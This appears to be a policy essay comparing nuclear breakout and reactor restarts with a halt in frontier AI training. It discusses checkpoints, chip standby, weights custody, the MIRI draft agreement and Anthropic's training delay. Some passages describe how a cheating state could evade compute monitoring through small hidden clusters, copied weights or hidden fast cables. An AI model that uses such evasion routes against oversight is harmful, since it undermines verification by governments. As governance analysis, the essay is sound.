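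The economist Thomas Schelling made the most serious objection. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), he describes "having" the bomb as a schedule of how many weapons a country could produce and how soon. Switzerland, he says, has no real army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States took about five years to build its first weapons, but a country that has built them before might need only weeks. On this view, disarmament changes the schedule but never reduces a country's capability to zero.

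Schelling then argues that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." When a major war begins or looks likely, each government has to assume that the others will rebuild their weapons, so each starts rebuilding its own. The first to finish has a brief monopoly and might bomb its enemy's weapons plants, or threaten to do so unless the enemy lets in people to dismantle them. Since every government can foresee this, each prepares to move first, with rehearsed plans to rebuild and lists of foreign plants to attack.

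Suppose two countries would each need four months to build a weapon, and one starts secretly. If the other notices after a month and starts at once, it finishes a month behind. If disablement had raised both breakout times to 15 months, the cheat would still finish a month ahead, because the lead depends on how long the other side takes to notice and on any difference between the two breakout times. But the time between discovery and the first weapon would rise from three months to 14. Slower restarts therefore give governments more time to stop the race by other means, though they do not remove the advantage of starting first.

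Alex Bollfrass, then at the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, argues in *Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass, 2009) that Schelling overrated what a country would gain by rearming. He writes that a few nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities but poor at defeating armies, and that destroying cities has not won wars. He accepts that every responsible government would have a plan to rearm but expects it to weigh the drawbacks first. He adds that the great powers would never have disarmed without better relations and a reliable way to punish violations, so a disarmed world would be calmer than Schelling fears.

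The last point is weaker than it looks, because relations good enough for a treaty can worsen afterwards. Sagan's stronger reply is that some leaders now tolerate new nuclear states because they trust their own weapons to deter those states. Without those weapons, he argues, leaders would take small violations more seriously and enforce the rules harder. That would shorten the response time, although nobody can test this prediction.

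The record of nuclear test bans only weakly supports Schelling's critics. The large nuclear powers have stayed able to test and have not raced to do so, but testing first in a crisis would not win a war. The race he feared would happen only if getting a result a few weeks early were valuable enough to decide the outcome.

A country that is ahead has a reason to keep a halt if a general restart would help its rivals more, so its readiness to restart is less alarming than that of a country trying to catch up. Siegfried Hecker argued in November 2025 that renewed nuclear weapons testing would help Russia and China more than the United States, which has done far more tests and has better computers. Other experts made much the same argument in *Experts* (Losey 2025).

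### Degrees of irreversibility

Diplomats have often tried to avoid this problem by asking for irreversible disarmament. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted "irreversibility" as a goal in 2000. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the 1994 freeze at Yongbyon for the United States, said in 2018 that he knew of no way to achieve it. He argued that the scientists and engineers who built a plant can build it again as long as they are alive and in the country.

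Scholars now mostly treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. In 2023, Elbahtimy proposed defining it as a quality of a disarmament process that limits the capacity to rearm. At the low end, a country dismantles its warheads but keeps every factory that made them, while at the high end it also gives up the means of production. The same year, Ritchie suggested aiming for "adequate" irreversibility, in which technical, legal and political barriers together make reversal very difficult and expensive. This fits the breakout-time test well, since the test gives a figure for how much technical delay is adequate.

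Public gestures are a poor guide to how hard a halt is to reverse. In May 2018 North Korea blew up three tunnel entrances at its nuclear test site in front of about two dozen foreign journalists. It invited no technical experts and let nobody bring monitoring equipment. A United Nations panel reported that North Korea had reopened the site by 2022. North Korea also began to dismantle a rocket engine test stand in 2018, removing mainly light or movable parts, and rebuilt it in about a week after talks failed in 2019.

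The civilian cases suggest that a halt should not be judged by readiness alone. Palisades was supposed to close permanently but has fuel in its core again, while the Fast Flux Test Facility stayed ready for years and never ran again, mainly because only Palisades found customers. A rival trying to predict a restart needs to know how much the owner wants the result as well as how fast the owner could get it. The main reason to negotiate over restart times is that the owner's desire can change in a few weeks, as it did at Palisades, and inspectors cannot prevent that.

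### Remedies

A halt can be cheap for the owner and still credible if the plant costs little to restart but takes a long time to do so. Cheaper restarts are usually faster too, but negotiators can get around this by removing a part that is affordable but slow to replace. The owner may then keep the rest of the plant dry, heated and staffed. If the halt is going to end by agreement, the parties can approve the order for the new part in advance, so the owner need not lose a year of output. An owner who breaks the agreement still has to wait for the part. This works only if nobody has hidden a spare, and Iran's secret purchase of tubes for the Arak reactor shows how easily someone could.

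Tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear warheads, decays by half every 12.3 years, or about 5.5% a year. Robert Kelley, a researcher in Stockholm, has proposed a treaty to stop making it. Inspectors would have to monitor only the production plants, because existing stocks would shrink without anyone's cooperation. The proposal faces strong opposition, since American production rose from 223 grams in 2007 to 3,300 grams in 2025, according to Williams.

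Outside custody means handing parts or materials to someone else. If they go to another country, the owner cannot get them back by expelling guards, so restarting takes longer. If they stay on the owner's territory under international guard, the owner can seize them quickly, but the seizure is obvious at once, so this arrangement only speeds up detection. Schelling disliked a version of outside custody called strategic escrow, in which governments would store their warheads away from the missiles under international supervision, because an enemy would know where the warheads were and could disable a whole force by hitting the stores or the roads from them. His objection is strong for weapons that have to survive a surprise attack but matters less for the parts of an idle factory, although an owner might still fear that the custodian would refuse to return them.

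Sagan suggests something similar for exports, which he calls a "return to sender" clause. A country that buys sensitive nuclear equipment would agree to close the plant and send the equipment back if it left the non-proliferation treaty. The weakness is that the country would have to cooperate just as it is leaving.

Equal restart times would remove one cause of Schelling's race. If one country could restart in four months and its rival needed 15, a secret start that went undetected for a month would put the faster country a year ahead. With equal times, it would be only a month ahead. But equal times are hard to arrange, because former nuclear powers would have more expertise than other countries, which Sagan calls being "more latent". Inspectors can count missing parts on both sides far more easily than they can compare the expertise of each side's engineers.

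Notice periods let a country leave an agreement without surprising anyone. The non-proliferation treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and the test-ban treaty would require six. If the owner of the frozen plant in the earlier example gave six months' notice and kept the seals on until the period ended, other governments could finish preparing their response before the restart began. A country that intends to cheat will ignore the notice period, but the rule still helps a little because a restart without notice is plainly a breach, and governments don't have to argue over what the country meant by it.

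Governments can also shorten the time they need to detect and respond to a restart. Sagan wants the United Nations Security Council to declare in advance that leaving the non-proliferation treaty after breaking its inspection rules is a threat to international peace. That would settle one argument before a crisis, though the council's permanent members could still block any action. NNSA (2026) announced on 30 September that it had set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve its ability to recognise small nuclear tests. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for American and Chinese visits to each other's nuclear sites.

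## How far the cases fit a halted AI training programme

A reactor stops and restarts as a whole, but the parts of a training programme could be in different states during a halt.

| Part | What standby would mean | Closest case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre and AI chips | Running existing models for users, or switched off under inspection | Micron's reassigned tools, or Iran's stored centrifuges | Chips can earn money during the halt and return to training quickly |
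| Saved models | Storage, with no further training | Yongbyon's spent fuel | Anyone with access can copy them |
| Code and methods | No use in large training runs | Intel's Fab 42, which opened with newer technology than planned | Improvement makes the halt harder to enforce |
| Staff | Other work, such as safety research | CERN's specialists during a long shutdown | Saved models can do some of their work |

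These differences make a halt cheaper for the owner than most of the earlier cases, and harder for rivals to trust.

### Chips that stay in use

An AI company that stops training can usually switch its chips to serving customers by changing software rather than equipment. With enough demand, the income could cover the cost of keeping the chips ready for training. Micron also reused its idle tools by moving them to newer production lines, but it could not quickly restore the old capacity.

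Selling the chips' capacity to customers during a halt is a cheap form of hot standby for the owner. It gives a rival little reassurance, because the chips stay powered and tested and could return to training within days. Customer contracts might slow that return, since the company would have to break them or find other chips to fulfil them, much as Constellation had to find new rights to supply the grid from its Crane nuclear plant.

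Scher and colleagues mention a way to slow the restart while the chips stay in use. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much more data traffic between chips than running a finished model does. Slow network cables would therefore let a data centre serve users but not train a large model. This form of disablement would cost the owner little, but it would fail if the owner had hidden fast cables.

New training methods might also need less traffic. In reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining, a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts at these tasks, a workload that looks similar to serving users.

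### Restarting from a checkpoint

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model behaves. Hardware often fails during a run, so the company regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the other data needed to resume training.

Meta reported in 2024 that the training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on about 16,000 chips, stopped 466 times in 54 days, and that 419 of the stops were unplanned. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time training, so each stop took up at most about 17 minutes on average.

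Meta's staff were on duty and its chips were already running, so these stops show how fast a restart can be in good conditions. After a year's halt, a company might have replaced chips or changed software, and it would have to check that the old run behaved as before. That could take days or weeks, compared with the 19 months the LHC took to restart after its long shutdown.

A checkpoint also preserves most of the work already done. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips can do 10²² arithmetic operations in 7.3 days. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would need about 12 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations. If the run had stopped with a tenth of the work left, finishing it would take a little over a day. Real clusters of that size are less efficient, and the company would still have to do the reinforcement learning, but resuming would be much faster than starting again. The stored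 fuel at Yongbyon saved North Korea time in a similar way.

Inspectors at Yongbyon could at least count the fuel rods and seal the cans. Model weights are harder to account for because they are a computer file, and a copy is as good as the original. An inspector can confirm that a stored file has not changed, but cannot prove that nobody kept another copy. Outside custody therefore does little for weights, though it can work for a reactor part. Weights could also be stolen during the halt, and a thief who took a checkpoint would gain most of the work that went into it. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic delayed the training partly to improve security for its weights.

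Some finished models in storage may be stronger than outsiders know. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the company's best public one. A halt on training alone would still let a company use such models in its own research.

### Methods that improve during the halt

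Researchers can test ideas in small training runs while the large ones are halted, so a company may restart with better methods than it had when it stopped. Intel benefited from a delay in this way at Fab 42. But if a halt is meant to prevent a particular result, better methods let the company reach that result sooner once it restarts.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. But Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limiting it would also slow the search for better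 methods.

A smaller training run is easier to hide. By the same calculation as before, 10,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in about four months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres of about that size, but are unsure about ones with 1,000 chips. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued during a halt, then after two years about 1,100 chips could reach the same capability in four months.

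The trend may not hold for small clusters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods whose benefit grows with the size of the run. In an invented example, one method multiplies efficiency by only 1.1 in a small run but by four in a run 100,000 times larger. A hidden project on a small cluster would gain little from such a method. A halted company might also overlook the method's value until it could run a large test, and then improve quickly after the restart.

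Progress can also speed up suddenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's published figures on how well its models predict unseen text. Since early 2026, the measure had improved about seven times as fast as from 2022 to 2025. These figures do not separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, but they show the risk of planning a long halt around an average rate of progress.

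An owner who halts a reactor stops the step that makes the plutonium, but an AI company that halts only pretraining may achieve very little if its research continues, because the research may matter more. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought the model behind this estimate slightly understated the effect. Using the same model, he found larger effects from a different restriction. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If the company kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work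 by about four.

### Staff on other projects

Rojas reported that Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to projects that include alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. This resembles a long shutdown at CERN, where specialists work on upgrades and are still there for the restart. Anthropic's employees also stay in practice, because safety research uses the same kinds of models and tools. Palisades, by contrast, had to win back people who had taken jobs elsewhere and train many newcomers.

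An AI company can also store some of its labour. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the research group METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI itself. A company that restarted with fewer researchers would still have its models, whereas Constellation could not store the labour of Crane's operators. Losing staff might therefore slow an AI restart less than a reactor restart, though the company would still need people who could judge the models' work.

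Ageing chips, departing staff, and leases and debt would add to the cost of a long halt.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the most detailed plans for an international halt. MIRI campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would run inspections. The draft limits the number of operations used in training.

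| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| More than 10²³ further operations on a model that already exists | Banned |

To get approval, a developer would have to submit its code, training data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. The technical body could ask for checkpoints during the run and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

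The limit in the last row of the table would also restrict what a company could do with a checkpoint. If it had stopped a 10²⁶-operation run with a tenth left, it would need 10²⁵ more operations, 100 times the limit. The draft would leave the weights in place but ban most further processing. It could do little more about many older models, because their developers have already published the weights.

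Governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared and monitored data centre. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands. Governments would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that owners could not write off chips and then use them in secret.

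The draft allows chips to keep running if inspectors can confirm that they are doing only permitted work. Otherwise the owner has to switch them off, and inspectors have to keep checking that they stay off. Switched-off chips would resemble the centrifuges that Iran stored at Natanz and later brought back into use. The council could also limit the yearly production of AI chips so that no country could stockpile them for use after leaving.

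Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary*, a country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that time, the council and the technical body could act to ensure that the country did not keep the ability to develop superintelligence, and it would have to cooperate. This is much stricter than the three months' notice in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would be hard to enforce against either leading member, the United States or China. The council makes decisions by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body. Unless an exception applied, whichever of the two was leaving could block action against itself, and the other would have to act alone. Inspectors could remove chips but could not be sure of removing every copy of the model weights.

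### Is the halt too easy to break?

Scher and colleagues raise the objection that, because the draft leaves chips intact, a country that broke the agreement might succeed before others could stop it. If governments decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They reply that strong verification and the will to enforce the rules should be enough, so the extra delay is not clearly worth the loss of useful AI. On the breakout-time test, they therefore rely on fast detection and response instead of a long restart time.

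That reply was more persuasive in 2025 than it is now. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on tracking computing power, because clusters too small for inspectors to watch might soon be dangerous. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, answered that Anthropic had said only that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the strongest may have used more. The figures' importance also depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities need.

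The MIRI draft offers some protection against this problem because its ban on training starts at 10²⁴ operations. But if the computing needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, a permitted run could match one of today's 10²⁶ runs in a little over four years. The draft therefore also bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that if only computing power were limited, AI could still advance through such research.

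Governments would enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Enforcement would be harder if AI systems did more of the research, since inspectors cannot interview them in the same way and a company can run many copies. Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring the use of existing models would also become harder as the models improved, so they want the halt to begin before AI can automate much of its own development.

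### When training could resume

The draft is vague about how the halt would end. It suggests these possible conditions but leaves the details "open to debate":

- researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years
- experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI
- a cautious, internationally monitored project is ready to continue the work

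World leaders could add other conditions for resuming, such as a plan for mass unemployment. The draft does not specify how many years of success would be enough or who would decide whether experts agreed. The consent rule is clearer, since either the United States or China could veto higher training limits. A company or country that wanted to resume would be like a Japanese reactor owner waiting for a governor's consent, except that the reactor owner has published technical standards to work towards.

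Scher and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for part of this. They would prefer to limit training according to what the resulting model could do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. At Browns Ferry, the NRC and TVA could write a list of repairs because they knew what was wrong with the plant. A precise list for AI written today might require the wrong things. Scher and colleagues also argue that since experts disagree about how hard alignment is, governments should prepare for a long pause and can shorten it later. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

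If an agreement leaves unclear what would end a halt, governments have less reason to join and more reason to prepare to leave. Negotiators could name the people who will judge the evidence and set dates for them to report, even if they cannot yet specify what evidence would be enough. The agreement's review conference, held every three years, would be a natural time for these reports.

Lifland wants a pause, with development resuming only if talks on an international slowdown fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. This condition depends on a rival's behaviour rather than on proof of safety. It could deter China from racing, but American leaders would have to stay ready to restart throughout the talks.

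*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, to which Lifland belongs, describes a plan that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor called it a temporary American and Chinese pause of frontier research. The plan allows some progress but makes all advances in methods public, so that no country can use them to build a secret lead. It deals with breakout by making new computing power easy to destroy if the deal collapses. Each country could control kill switches in the other's new data centres, or both could build their new data centres in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. Chips could then stay in full use without being available to a country that broke the deal. However, a kill switch would have to work when needed, and a false alarm could destroy equipment worth billions of dollars.

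In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on training that each company would promise not to cross until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. He suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Like the MIRI draft, this proposal ties a restart to progress on safety, but it breaks the decision into smaller steps.

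Perplexity is a poor measure of what such a halt would have to cover. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining result but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that open-weight models at constant perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models. If this also held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Kaplan pointed out that companies stopped at a limit could also spend the time looking for better training methods.

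Anthropic's delay is also conditional, and the company will judge its own readiness. ABC News reported that it will extend the delay past January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Outsiders may find it hard to tell what has stopped. A satellite can show that no steam is rising from a reactor, but a data centre that has switched from training to serving users would look much the same from outside as it did before. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false pause.
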